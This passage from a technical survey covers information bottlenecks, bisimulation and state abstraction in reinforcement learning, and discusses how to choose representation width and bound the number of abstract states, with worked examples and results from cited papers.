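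They prove that the number of samples needed grows with (SA)², where S is the number of endogenous states and A the number of actions, and does not depend directly on the number of exogenous states. With nine positions and five actions, (SA)² is 2,025, but it would be about 2 billion if every combination of position and frame counted as a state. The proof requires the endogenous part to be nearly deterministic.

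In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021), Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues found that two of the popular objectives they studied can, even in theory, produce representations that lack information the optimal policy needs. This can happen under mild and common assumptions about the environment.

### RepDIB: two bottlenecks on top of an existing target

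RepDIB, the method that Islam and colleagues tested on the robot arm, has no target of its own. It adds two bottlenecks to an encoder that already trains on some self-supervised objective, meaning one that needs no labels, such as inverse dynamics. It works in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the observation into a vector.
2. A Gaussian bottleneck adds noise to the vector, with the usual KL penalty and β set to 0.01.
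3. Vector quantisation replaces each of G groups of coordinates, which the paper calls factors, with one of L codes.
4. The program joins the G codes into a vector as long as the original, and the objective uses this vector.

The width therefore stays the same, while the discrete step limits the rate to G log₂ L bits.

| Experiments | Feature width | Codes per group, L | Groups, G | Limit in bits |
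|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 128 | 50 | 8, 16, 32 | 45, 90, 181 |
| Simulated robots | 1,024 | 50 | 8, 16, 32 | 45, 90, 181 |
| Offline tasks | 256 | 512 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 36, 72, 144, 288 |

These limits are loose for 6-by-6 mazes, where the agent's position takes at most 5.2 bits and a single group of 50 codes could label every cell. The smallest setting allows almost nine times as many bits. The codebooks alone therefore do little to make the encoder drop irrelevant detail, and the Gaussian penalty probably removes much of it. The ablations are consistent with this, because neither bottleneck alone gave the expected gains in the offline tests with distractors.

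In the online maze tests, the encoder first learned from random movement in an empty grid. An agent then learned to reach goals in that grid and in two mazes with spiral walls. With RepDIB, the agent did better than an ordinary DQN agent, which learns action values directly, and explored more of the maze.

The simulated robots were a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, with four tasks each. The baseline, Proto-RL, sorts observations into clusters and explores without reward by visiting a wide range of states. Islam and colleagues pretrained agents this way for up to 2 million steps, then trained them on the rewarded tasks. RepDIB improved learning on those tasks in most cases, usually with the larger numbers of groups. Longer pretraining sometimes made Proto-RL worse at the rewarded tasks, a known problem with such methods, while the version with RepDIB kept improving.

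Islam and colleagues ran offline tests on recorded data from four Atari games, placing an unrelated photograph beside the game screen and changing it every episode. They trained the encoder on multi-step inverse dynamics, then trained a sequence model called Decision Transformer to choose actions from the encoder's output. The scores are averages over five seeds, with the reported spread.

| Game | Without RepDIB | With RepDIB |
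|---|---|---|
| Pong | 11.4 ± 2.7 | 12.8 ± 2.6 |
| Qbert | 879 ± 745 | 1,100 ± 898 |
| Breakout | 19.8 ± 3.1 | 41.8 ± 7.3 |
| Seaquest | 915 ± 126 | 1,058 ± 117 |

RepDIB scored higher in every game, but only the gain in Breakout was large compared with the spread. These runs used 32 groups, although four groups usually did best in a separate comparison on two Atari games. The best number of groups therefore differs between Atari and the simulated robots, and Islam and colleagues offer no rule for choosing it. They did not vary the number of codes per group within any set of experiments.

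RepDIB was tested in offline control from images, with either a still picture or a video behind the robot and with three objectives: multi-step inverse dynamics, one-step inverse dynamics and the contrastive objective DRIML. It improved results when the background contained distractors. With a plain background it made little difference, and with DRIML it did not always beat the baseline. This suggests that the gain comes from removing distractors rather than from a generally better network.

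A robot arm made random moves for six hours, which gave 14,000 samples. The encoder again trained on multi-step inverse dynamics. Islam and colleagues then tested how well they could predict the arm's position and the time step from the representation. The time step indicates how much of the changing background remains. With both bottlenecks, the position was almost perfectly predictable, and less of the background remained than with the discrete bottleneck alone. The inverse-dynamics target gives the encoder no reason to store the background but doesn't penalise storing it, so the bottleneck adds that penalty.

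Discretisation can also remove useful information. In a test outside reinforcement learning, Islam and colleagues applied it to models that recognise human activities from video and wearable sensors. Discretising only the combined signal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 71.8 to 63.2 per cent for one model and from 69.4 to 57.5 for another. When they also discretised each sensor's signal before combining them, the second model recovered its original score.

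### Bottlenecks for agents that must generalise

Even without distractors, an agent can learn irrelevant detail by memorising its training levels. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) uses an information penalty to discourage this. Early in training, an agent sees only a few states near the start of the task, so accidental correlations are common. Theory for supervised learning suggests that more compressed features generalise better when data are scarce. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee robustness when the data keep shifting, as they do in reinforcement learning.

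One method places a Gaussian bottleneck between the observation and an actor-critic agent. It treats the action as the target and weights it by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action. The argument is only formal, because advantages average to zero under the policy and so cannot be normalised into probabilities. The resulting update is still sensible, since it is the ordinary policy gradient plus the bottleneck's KL penalty.

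The bottleneck's noise can make the agent take a bad action that ends an episode early. It also makes value estimates less reliable and disturbs the correction that the algorithm applies to data collected by an earlier version of the policy. Selective noise injection removes the noise when the agent collects data or estimates values, using the mean μ instead of a random draw. The policy update then combines a gradient computed without noise, weighted by λ, with one computed with noise, weighted by 1 − λ.

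If λ is 1, noise never affects the policy, so only the penalty acts on σ, moving it to 1. The penalty per coordinate becomes ½μ², an ordinary penalty on large activations. At any λ, the agent collects data with a noiseless μ, whose information rate has no firm limit. The penalty therefore influences which features the network learns but does not cap the information that reaches the agent's actions.

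Igl and colleagues report that the combined method beat the previous best results by a large margin on MultiRoom mazes and on Coinrun, a platform game in which agents train on a fixed set of levels and then play new ones.

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar penalty to tasks whose physics or layout changes after training. A large β at the start can cancel the gradient from the reward before the agent has learned anything, so they begin without a penalty and raise β gradually. The encoder learns what is useful first and discards the rest later. (Their modified reward has the same sign error as InfoBot's, with the penalty added instead of subtracted.)

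Their clearest result is on CartPole, where an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and can score at most 200. In training, the push force ranged from 7 to 13 and the pole length from 0.45 to 0.55. The ordinary agent failed at new pole lengths. The agent with the bottleneck coped with almost every test setting, with forces from 1 to 40 and lengths from 0.1 to 1.7. It also scored above 195 with forces of 80 and 160 and poles up to 6.8 long.

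The result depends heavily on β. Lu and colleagues tested the agent on 20 new CartPole settings, and the number it solved rose as β increased from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, then fell sharply. By contrast, agents trained on three mazes learned a fourth about twice as fast as the baseline with β at 0.05, while a β of 0.0001 gave no benefit. On a simulated cheetah, agents with and without the bottleneck did worse when the density of its body was outside the training range, but the bottleneck helped at most densities, especially low ones.

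### Merging states with the same rewards and futures

Reward prediction and next-state prediction complement each other if the agent predicts its own next representation instead of the next image. The agent then doesn't have to predict background video that its representation leaves out. Bisimulation is based on this idea.

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of bisimilar states with the same probabilities. Two images with the arm and the marker in the same places are bisimilar regardless of what the television shows. Many groupings satisfy the definition, including one that puts each state in its own group. The coarsest grouping discards the most information, and an agent that uses it can still act optimally.

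For images, researchers usually learn a distance instead of exact groups:

d(x₁,x₂) = c_R |r₁ − r₂| + c_T D(x₁,x₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two states, D measures how far apart their next-state distributions are (using d itself), and c_R and c_T are weights. Training moves the codes until the distance between them matches d. Two images that differ only in the video should have a distance of zero and therefore the same code.

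Luo and colleagues prove this for the exact bisimulation distance, but that distance is hard to estimate. The methods they tested use approximations that compare states only under the current policy. Such an approximation can separate two bisimilar images if the policy reacts to the video, for instance by choosing between equally good actions based on the frame. The methods also use rewards that older versions of the policy collected.

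### Do these losses beat simpler agents?

Luo and colleagues compared five methods that learn a distance with two agents that don't, SAC and DeepMDP. SAC is a standard actor-critic algorithm, and DeepMDP adds losses for predicting the reward and the next code. They used 20 control tasks with state vectors and 14 with images, in 370 combinations of task and noise. SAC and DeepMDP were strong baselines on both types of input. DBC, which earlier papers often used for comparison, was consistently the worst. Among the methods that learn a distance, SimSR did best on state vectors and RAP on images.

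Much of the variation came from layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a layer's outputs. These are the average returns, out of a possible 1,000, over the six state-vector tasks that Luo and colleagues studied in detail:

| Method | Learns a distance | Without layer normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
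| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

SimSR already has its own normalisation and a loss for predicting the next code. With layer normalisation, DeepMDP matches it without learning a distance.

A second test isolated the effect of the distance loss. Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on that loss alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. They scored each encoder with a denoising factor:

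(N − P)/(N + P)

P is the average distance between the codes of two observations that share a task state but differ in noise, and N is the average distance between the codes of two random observations. If P is 1 and N is 3, the factor is 0.5. A perfect encoder scores 1. The distance loss removed some noise, but less than a loss for predicting the next code did. Adding the distance loss to the prediction loss generally brought no further improvement.

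Luo and colleagues also found that greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test in this literature, were not much harder than plain ones for SAC and DeepMDP, so a method can do well on that test without being good at removing distractors. Independent random noise on every background pixel was the hardest of their image settings.

The newest bisimulation method performs better. VIBES, the world model by Freed and colleagues, targets the groups directly and does not learn a distance. At each step, its objective adds up

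log p(zₜ|zₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) − log p_adv(zₜ|history) + log p(rₜ|zₜ,aₜ)

The first term measures how well the model predicts the next latent state from the current one. The second subtracts the same measure for an adversary, a network that makes the prediction from all past images and actions. If the adversary is optimal, the two terms together average at most zero, and they reach zero only when the latent state contains everything in the history that helps with the prediction. The third term favors accurate prediction of the reward.

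Freed and colleagues prove that, where the exact optimum is attainable, the best encoder groups histories into bisimilar classes. But the theorem does not require the encoder to discard anything, because an encoder that kept the whole history would score just as well. The pressure to discard comes from a bottleneck with fixed capacity. The encoder outputs a mean of length 1 with 50 coordinates, and the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. The formula for a Gaussian channel then limits the latent state to

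(50/2) log₂(1 + 1/(50 × 0.01²)) ≈ 191 bits per step

VIBES was tested on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, where the background, the robot's colour and the camera angle change at once. Each score is an average return after 500,000 steps, measured with background videos the agent had not seen in training.

| Agent | Six-task average | Reaching a randomly placed target |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 |
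| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 |
| HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation world model | 599 | 598 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 | 360 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 |

VIBES beat DreamerV3, a strong world-model agent that reconstructs images, by 424 points. The architecture accounts for about 140 of these, since VIBES with reconstruction scored 417. Replacing reconstruction with prediction of rewards and latent states, a combination similar to DeepMDP's, adds 189. This is the largest share of the gain, a little under half, which agrees with the results of Luo and colleagues. The adversary adds the last 95. The results in the last column support the argument about markers. Freed and colleagues suggest that many competing methods neglect the target because the agent's actions cannot move it.

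The advantage over DreamerV3 disappeared in two robot manipulation tasks, where the background was a photographed room that stayed still during each episode. DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851, and VIBES scored 562 and 757, but the differences were not statistically significant. VIBES had about a third as many parameters and collected half as much experience. Its representation also contained less information about the background. On the cube-lifting task, 41 per cent of a frame's nearest neighbours in DreamerV3's latent space showed the same room as that frame, compared with 8 per cent for VIBES and about 1 per cent expected by chance.

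Freed and colleagues set both the width, 50 coordinates, and the noise level before training. In this design, doubling the width to 100 coordinates with the same noise would raise the limit on the rate from 191 to about 333 bits. Their theory does not cover how much capacity a task needs, and they leave a bottleneck that learns its own noise level to future work.

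## Why an information penalty does not determine a width

In all the methods described so far, the designers chose the width before training, as Freed and colleagues did with the 50 coordinates of VIBES. The penalty in these methods measures rate, and a given rate is compatible with almost any width. Theory gives a width when the input and the target are both Gaussian, but it relies on conditions that reinforcement learning rarely meets.

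### How many coordinates 4 bits need

Suppose a coordinate of Z equals one feature of the input plus Gaussian noise, and the feature itself has a Gaussian distribution. The coordinate then carries

½ log₂(1 + S) bits

where S is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the feature divided by the variance of the noise. One coordinate with a ratio of 255 carries ½ log₂ 256, or 4 bits. Eight coordinates with a ratio of 1 carry half a bit each, which is also 4 bits.

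| Coordinates | Ratio S in each | Bits in each | Total | Noise σ if each coordinate has variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 4 | 4 bits | 0.06 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 4 bits | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 bits | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 bits | 0.71 |

The training penalty is the same for all four rows. If the features are independent and the encoder scales each coordinate to a total variance of 1, the overall distribution of Z matches the unit Gaussian prior, and the penalty exactly equals the rate, which is 4 bits, or 2.77 nats, for each row. The best choice depends on whether precise knowledge of one feature or rough knowledge of eight is more useful for the task.

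*Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) gives an example in which 2.5 bits of information can all go into one of two coordinates or be split between them. Every split shrinks the region where the input probably lies by the same factor, about 5.7. But the splits retain different amounts of information about the target, and that difference is the only basis for preferring one split to another.

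### Packing several numbers into one

Without noise, the same information can fit into a representation of any width. For example, alternating the digits of 0.437 and 0.982 gives 0.493872, and reading every other digit recovers both numbers. *Borel Isomorphic Dimensionality Reduction of Data and Supervised Learning* (Hatko, 2013), an undergraduate project, used reversible maps of this general kind to reduce speech recordings from 256 numbers to 16, and a nearest-neighbour classifier lost very little accuracy.

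Reversibly re-coding a pair of numbers as a single number leaves mutual information unchanged, so both versions score the same on the bottleneck objective. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, criticise the objective because this invariance prevents it from favouring representations that are robust to small disturbances or easy for the decoder to read. They add that a low rate does not imply a small or simple network.

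In practice, the decoder is the obstacle to such packing. A change from 0.499999 to 0.500000 in the packed number turns the pair (0.499, 0.999) into (0.500, 0.000), and a neural network has difficulty learning a function with such jumps. Wu and Verdú (2011), in *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, prove a limit on width from this kind of consideration. They require the decoder to be Lipschitz, which means that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input. If such a decoder recovers a signal of n numbers exactly, except with probability ε, the number of coordinates k satisfies

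k ≥ d − εn

Here d is the information dimension of the signal, which measures how fast its entropy grows as one rounds it more finely. A number spread evenly over an interval has dimension 1, and a number with finitely many values has dimension 0. A number that is zero 70 per cent of the time and continuous otherwise has dimension 0.3. A signal of 100 independent numbers of this kind therefore needs at least 30 coordinates, or 29 if the decoder may fail 1 per cent of the time. *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (2013) restricts a related result to Lipschitz functions because reversible maps from many coordinates to one exist without that restriction.

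This limit comes from the smoothness of the decoder and does not depend on the rate. It also applies only to exact recovery, since a steep enough decoder can get arbitrarily close with a single coordinate. An agent doesn't have to reconstruct its input, but similar reasoning applies to its actions. If a smooth decoder reads only Z, the width must be at least the number of independent directions in which its actions vary. The simulated cheetah's action has six numbers, so this minimum is at most six.

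### No term for width

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is expected return minus β times the rate, and the width d appears nowhere in it. Let V(d) be the best score that a bottleneck with d coordinates can reach. Any solution with d coordinates also works with d + 1, because the decoder can ignore the extra coordinate, which adds nothing to the penalty if it stays at the prior. It follows that

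V(d + 1) ≥ V(d)

A narrower bottleneck therefore never improves the objective, except with the approximate penalty in the bandwidth bottleneck. V may stop rising at some width, which would be a reasonable definition of the width the task needs at that β. But to find this width, a designer would have to solve the problem at several widths and compare the scores.

### The task changes with the policy

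The original bottleneck problem starts from a fixed joint distribution of the input X and the target Y, so the best trade-off between compression and relevance is a property of the data. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy determines which inputs the agent sees. Tiwari and colleagues treat the set of attainable states as induced by the learned policies.

Suppose a robot can cross a hall where five people are walking, or take a longer route through an empty corridor. In the hall, Z has to hold the positions of the robot and all five people, which takes 12 numbers on a flat floor. In the corridor, Z needs only the robot's position, which takes 2. Raising β far enough shifts the preferred route from the hall to the corridor. A bottleneck too narrow for 12 numbers might also make the robot take the corridor, so the width can affect the policy that was supposed to determine it.

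Reinforcement learning provides no target Y. The best action is hard to use as Y because it is unknown until the agent has solved the task, and there may be more than one. If two paths around a pillar are equally short, a policy that always goes left is optimal. A policy that goes left when the wall is red and right when it is blue is also optimal, but it needs more information.

### Unused coordinates

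An encoder may leave some of its coordinates at the prior for every input. A natural way to count the others is to average each coordinate's KL penalty over many inputs and see how many exceed a small threshold. Suppose 12 of 128 coordinates exceed it and the rest sit exactly at the prior. The rest then carry no information, so some network with 12 coordinates could reproduce the behaviour, and 12 is an upper limit on the width this policy needs.

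Finding 12 coordinates in use does not show that 11 would fail, since the encoder may have spread over 12 coordinates what would fit in fewer. The count also depends on β. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) studies abrupt changes in the best representation as β varies. It cites Rezende and Viola, who observed such changes in 2018 in the β-VAE, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data under a weighted KL penalty.

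The prior also affects how many coordinates pass the threshold, because training minimises an upper bound on the rate. When one coordinate carries 1 bit about a feature, the bound can be as low as 0.69 nats. When two equally noisy copies of the feature together carry the same 1 bit, the bound is at least 0.92 nats, because the copies are correlated and the prior treats coordinates as independent. The penalty therefore tends to gather a feature into one coordinate, although the true rate is the same either way. A constant offset from the prior instead raises the count, because the coordinate passes the threshold without carrying any information.

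Averaging over steps can also make a coordinate that matters look unused. If an agent needs 1 bit about the goal at one junction in every hundred steps, the coordinate that supplies it carries about 0.007 nats per step on average. A threshold of 0.01 nats would classify it as unused, and removing it would make the agent guess at the junction. The task may still need a coordinate that carries no information. In Pei and Hou's failed attempt with a critic network, for example, the count of used coordinates would have been zero.

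Spare coordinates may also help training even if the finished agent ignores them. Amjad and Geiger mention a similar suggestion about neural networks in general, which often keep their accuracy after researchers delete a large share of the weights. A new agent trained with 12 coordinates from the start might therefore do worse than the one with 128.

### Gaussian variables: a case where β sets the width

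*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solved the original problem exactly when X and Y are jointly Gaussian. The best Z is a linear projection of X plus Gaussian noise, and β determines how many directions the projection uses.

The directions come from the matrix

Σ_{x|y} Σ_x⁻¹

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of X, and Σ_{x|y} is the covariance that remains once Y is known. The eigenvectors of this matrix give the directions in which to project X. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i that Y leaves unexplained, and it lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, knowing Y removes 80 per cent of the variance. If λ is 1, the direction has nothing to do with Y.

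With β as the weight on the penalty, direction i enters Z when

β < 1 − λᵢ

(Chechik and colleagues put their β on the retained information, so their threshold is 1/(1 − λᵢ) and directions enter as β rises.) The threshold reflects how much information about Y each additional bit about X provides. Galstyan and colleagues show that for the first small amount of information along a direction, this yield is 1 − λ. If the feature has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², the yield of the next small amount is

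(1 − λ)σ² / (λ + σ²)

The yield from a direction falls towards zero as the noise shrinks. The best encoder adds information along a direction until the yield drops to β, and leaves out any direction whose initial yield is below β.

Suppose three directions have λ equal to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Their thresholds are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and X contains 1.61 bits about Y in total.

| β | Coordinates in use | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) |
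|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 bits | 0.66 bits |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.93 bits | 1.01 bits |
| 0.05 | 3 | 5.49 bits | 1.49 bits |

At β = 0.3, the first coordinate carries 1.61 bits and the second 0.32. The best width also depends on the rate, with one coordinate up to 1.29 bits, two from there to 3.88 bits, and three above that. The second coordinate is unused until the first carries 1.29 bits because, below that point, additional information along the first direction yields more than 0.4 bits of relevant information per bit, the most the second direction can yield.

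Counting the used coordinates is reliable here. Chechik and colleagues do not limit the width of Z in advance, and they give an algorithm that shrinks the unneeded directions to zero. In a test with four directions and a β at which only two were needed, the algorithm converged to the right values within 20 steps from each of ten random starts. In another application, Galstyan and colleagues encode the position and velocity of a randomly driven mass on a spring to predict its future position and velocity, so Z never needs more than two coordinates.

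The result has two limits even when its assumptions hold. First, the designer still has to choose β, and the width depends on that choice. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that uses the same directions, usually sets their number with a significance test instead. Second, the theorem gives the width only for a Gaussian Z. Alternating the digits of two Gaussian coordinates would produce a single number with the same I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) as the pair, although no linear encoder could compute it.

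### Limits on the number of codes

If the input X has a finite number of possible values, |X|, then for any target, a Z with |X| + 1 codes can achieve the best trade-off at every rate. Benger, Asoodeh and Chen (2023), in *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight*, trace this bound to Witsenhausen and Wyner in 1975.

The proof represents each code z as a point with |X| + 1 coordinates. The first |X| − 1 specify the distribution p(x|z) over the inputs, and the other two are the uncertainty about X and about Y that remains once z is known. The average of these points, weighted by how often each code occurs, determines both the rate and the information about Y. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in m dimensions is also a weighted average of at most m + 1 of them. So |X| + 2 codes are enough to keep the same rate and information about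 Y, and an extension of the theorem reduces this to |X| + 1.

Benger and colleagues show that the limit cannot be lower in general. In their example, X takes one of three or more values with equal probability, and Y is a noisy copy of X whose errors are spread evenly over the other values. Above a critical rate, the best Z needs one code for each value of X. Below that rate, it needs one more code, a blank that carries no information and that the encoder uses more often as the rate falls. Heavier compression can therefore require more codes. For the objective with a fixed β, |X| codes are always enough. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) extends this to every rate in a theorem that the example disproves.

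These limits do not help with images in practice. An 84-by-84 colour frame has 21,168 numbers with 256 levels each, which gives 2 to the power 169,344 possible frames, and the limit allows a separate code for each. If we count only a million recorded frames, the limit is still about a million codes, or 20 bits, which is enough to memorise every frame. The number of codes also does not determine the width, because a million codes fit in one integer or in 20 binary coordinates.

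Hirche and Winter (2020), in *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function*, derive an approximate limit that depends on the target instead of the input. They merge inputs that give nearly the same probabilities for Y, within a tolerance ε, and show that

(2/ε) to the power |Y|

codes are enough for a small loss. With ten labels and ε = 0.01, that is about 10²³ codes for a loss of at most 0.21 bits. The limit is much lower if each input has exactly one correct label, because ten codes then lose nothing. The equivalent for an Atari agent that always picks the same one of 18 actions in a given state is 18 codes, one for each action. This is correct but of little use, because Z is then the action itself and the encoder has to do all the work of the policy.

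### Which assumptions reinforcement learning breaks

| Assumption | Result that needs it | Situation in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A known target Y | Both | The agent has a reward, and the best action is unknown |
| A fixed distribution of inputs | Both | The inputs change as the policy changes |
| Gaussian variables and a linear encoder | Gaussian width | Images, discrete actions and neural networks |
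| Few possible inputs | Code count | Camera images are almost never identical |
| The exact optimum for the exact rate | Both | Gradient steps on an upper bound |

Researchers may be able to close some of these gaps. Chechik and colleagues expect similar jumps in dimension for other distributions, though they have a formula only for the Gaussian case. Bounds for particular control problems fix the dynamics and the cost in advance. Researchers can also freeze a trained policy and use its actions as the target, which fixes both the target and the distribution of inputs.

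For a noiseless linear controller acting on a Gaussian state, the action determines the state exactly along some directions, where λ is 0, and contains no information about the rest, where λ is 1. By the theorem, all the useful directions would enter the representation together as soon as β falls below 1, and there are at most as many of them as there are coordinates in the action. Each then carries unlimited information, so the penalty no longer limits the rate. This width would also describe only the finished controller, and it could be too narrow for an agent still learning the task, which visits other states and may need other features.

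## Theoretical bounds on bits and on the number of abstract states

The limit of 18 codes for a trained Atari agent applies to the finished policy and does not account for how the agent learned it. Research on state abstraction studies how many abstract states an agent needs to plan or learn well. Results from information theory and control theory give the minimum number of bits an agent must take in to reach a given performance. All of these results assume some knowledge of the task that an agent may not have before training.

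### One abstract state per action

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman proved how five rules for merging states affect planning and Q-learning. Planning computes a policy from a known model of the environment. Q-learning estimates action values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the last action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the results, which amount to the following:

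| States merge if they share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal action values | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the policy it implies is optimal |
| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

The last rule never produces more abstract states than there are actions, but it can prevent the agent from learning the right policy. Suppose a game has a start state, two rooms, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, going left gives no reward and leads to room A, while going right gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to room B. Either action ends the game in both rooms. Going left there gives no reward, while going right gives 1 in room A and 0.2 in room B, so right is the best action in both. The best policy is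 to go left and then right, which returns 0.9. Going right twice returns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

The two rooms have the same best action, so the rule merges them. Two abstract states can still represent the best policy, but Q-learning assigns the merged room a single value v, somewhere between 0.2 and 1. At the start, left is worth 0.9v and right is worth 0.1 + 0.9v. Right always looks better by 0.1, so the agent goes to room B and gets 0.28, and more training doesn't help. An actor-critic agent has the same problem if it estimates future reward from a value network whose only input is the merged state.

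A method that compares whole policies by their returns would avoid the problem. There are only four fixed policies here, with returns of 0.9, 0.28, 0.1 and 0. Walsh and colleagues also note that policy search may still work with this kind of abstraction.

They illustrate the difference in size with a grid world where the agent can also change a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. With d = 100, the full problem has 10,000 states per location. An abstraction that preserves the optimal action values has to keep the colour, so it has 100 states per location. One that preserves the best action and its value needs only the location. One that preserves only the best action also drops the vertical coordinate, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

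If the agent makes only one decision, merging states cannot distort the value of later decisions, and the minimum number of codes can be calculated exactly. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) calculates this minimum for a controller that reads a few internal features of a language model and chooses whether the model should ask for clarification, refuse or assist. Suppose that refusing is the only mistake in one situation, assisting the only mistake in a second, and asking the only mistake in a third. Any two of these situations share an acceptable response, but no response is acceptable in all three. If the controller gives all three the same code, the best it can do is choose at random, which is a mistake a third of the time, whereas two codes are enough to avoid mistakes.

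In general, the minimum is the smallest number of labels that splits up every group of situations that has no good response common to all of them. It never exceeds m, the number of available responses. Li and Shen prove that checking groups of at most m situations is enough.

An encoder can have enough codes and still use them badly. Li and Shen tested controllers that chose among three responses, for which three codes are always enough. The controllers saw two on/off features, which give four possible codes, and the text of the policy that the model had to follow. On 96 situations with responses scored by human raters, the best possible controller of this kind had an average loss 0.117 higher than one with full information, on a scale from 0 to 1. With features from a second training run, the difference was 0.108. The features gave the same code to situations that needed different responses.

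### Merging states that are nearly equivalent

Exact rules merge very little when no two states are quite alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow a tolerance ε. Two states may merge if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for the merged problem loses at most

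2ε/(1 − γ)²

in value from any starting state. The proof has three steps. Merging changes the estimated action values by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may therefore overrate one action and underrate another, which makes its choice up to 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best one. It can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of these mistakes adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

This bound also limits the number of abstract states. Every action value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so we can divide this range into intervals of length ε and merge states whose values fall in the same interval for every action. With A actions, this gives at most

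[1/(ε(1 − γ))] to the power A

abstract states, however many states the environment has. With γ = 0.95, values lie between 0 and 20. Limiting the loss to a tenth of the maximum, or 2, requires ε = 0.0025, which gives 8,000 intervals per action. Two actions then need at most 64 million abstract states, and the 18 Atari actions need at most about 10⁷⁰, or 233 bits. The limit is finite but far too large to be useful, as was Hirche and Winter's limit for the original bottleneck problem, which also grows exponentially with the number of targets.

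Abel and colleagues tested the rule on five small problems, also with γ = 0.95. At this discount factor, the guarantee rules out no loss once ε reaches 0.025, because the permitted loss is then 20, the maximum value. In a taxi task with 626 states, the abstraction kept its full value up to about that point, while the number of abstract states had already started to fall. Merging more states after that reduced the value, probably because the agent could no longer reach the goal. In two other tasks, a larger ε reduced the number of states with little or no loss of value. On a random problem with 100 states, no two states had identical values, so exact merging could not reduce the number of states, but the number of states and the value both fell smoothly as ε increased.

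To apply the rule, Abel and colleagues first solved each problem completely, which an agent that needs an abstraction cannot do. They also give a bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions, which doesn't require solving the problem first. This bound is much looser, because it grows with the number of original states and has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). For 626 states and γ = 0.95, ε must be below about 0.000002 for the bound to guarantee anything.

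### The least information for a given loss

Rate-distortion theory replaces the number of codes with the number of bits. For a signal X and a compressed version X̂, it defines

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), subject to an average error of at most D

The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest rate that keeps the average error within D, and it falls as D increases. In decision problems, the natural measure of error is lost reward.

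Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, apply this idea to an agent that learns from an expert. They want an abstraction φ that minimises

E[V_expert(s) − V_φ(s)] + β|S_φ|

where |S_φ| is the number of abstract states and the average is over the states the expert visits. (Their β multiplies the value loss instead, so it is the reciprocal of this one.) They know of no efficient way to minimise this, so their algorithm uses a deterministic information bottleneck:

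E[KL(π_expert‖π_φ)] + βH(S_φ)

Their main theorem is that a function of the second objective is an upper bound on the first. The proof has to connect entropy to the number of abstract states, and KL divergence to lost value.

The number of abstract states that each account for more than a fraction δ of visits is at most roughly H(S_φ)/(δ log₂(1/δ)). With 3 bits of entropy and δ = 0.01, this gives about 45 states. Eight equally common states also have 3 bits of entropy, so the bound can be loose. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues found it loose in their experiments compared with the number of states the algorithm produced.

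A more serious problem is that the paper's lemma relating KL divergence to value does not account for how mistakes accumulate over time. According to the lemma, if the average KL divergence between two policies is at most k, their values differ on average by at most √(2k) times the maximum value. Suppose an expert always takes an action that gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in the same state. With γ = 0.99, its value is 100. A second policy takes the same action 99 per cent of the time, but otherwise moves to a state where it gets no reward forever. The KL divergence is only 0.01 nats, so by the lemma the loss should be at most about 14. The actual loss is about 50.

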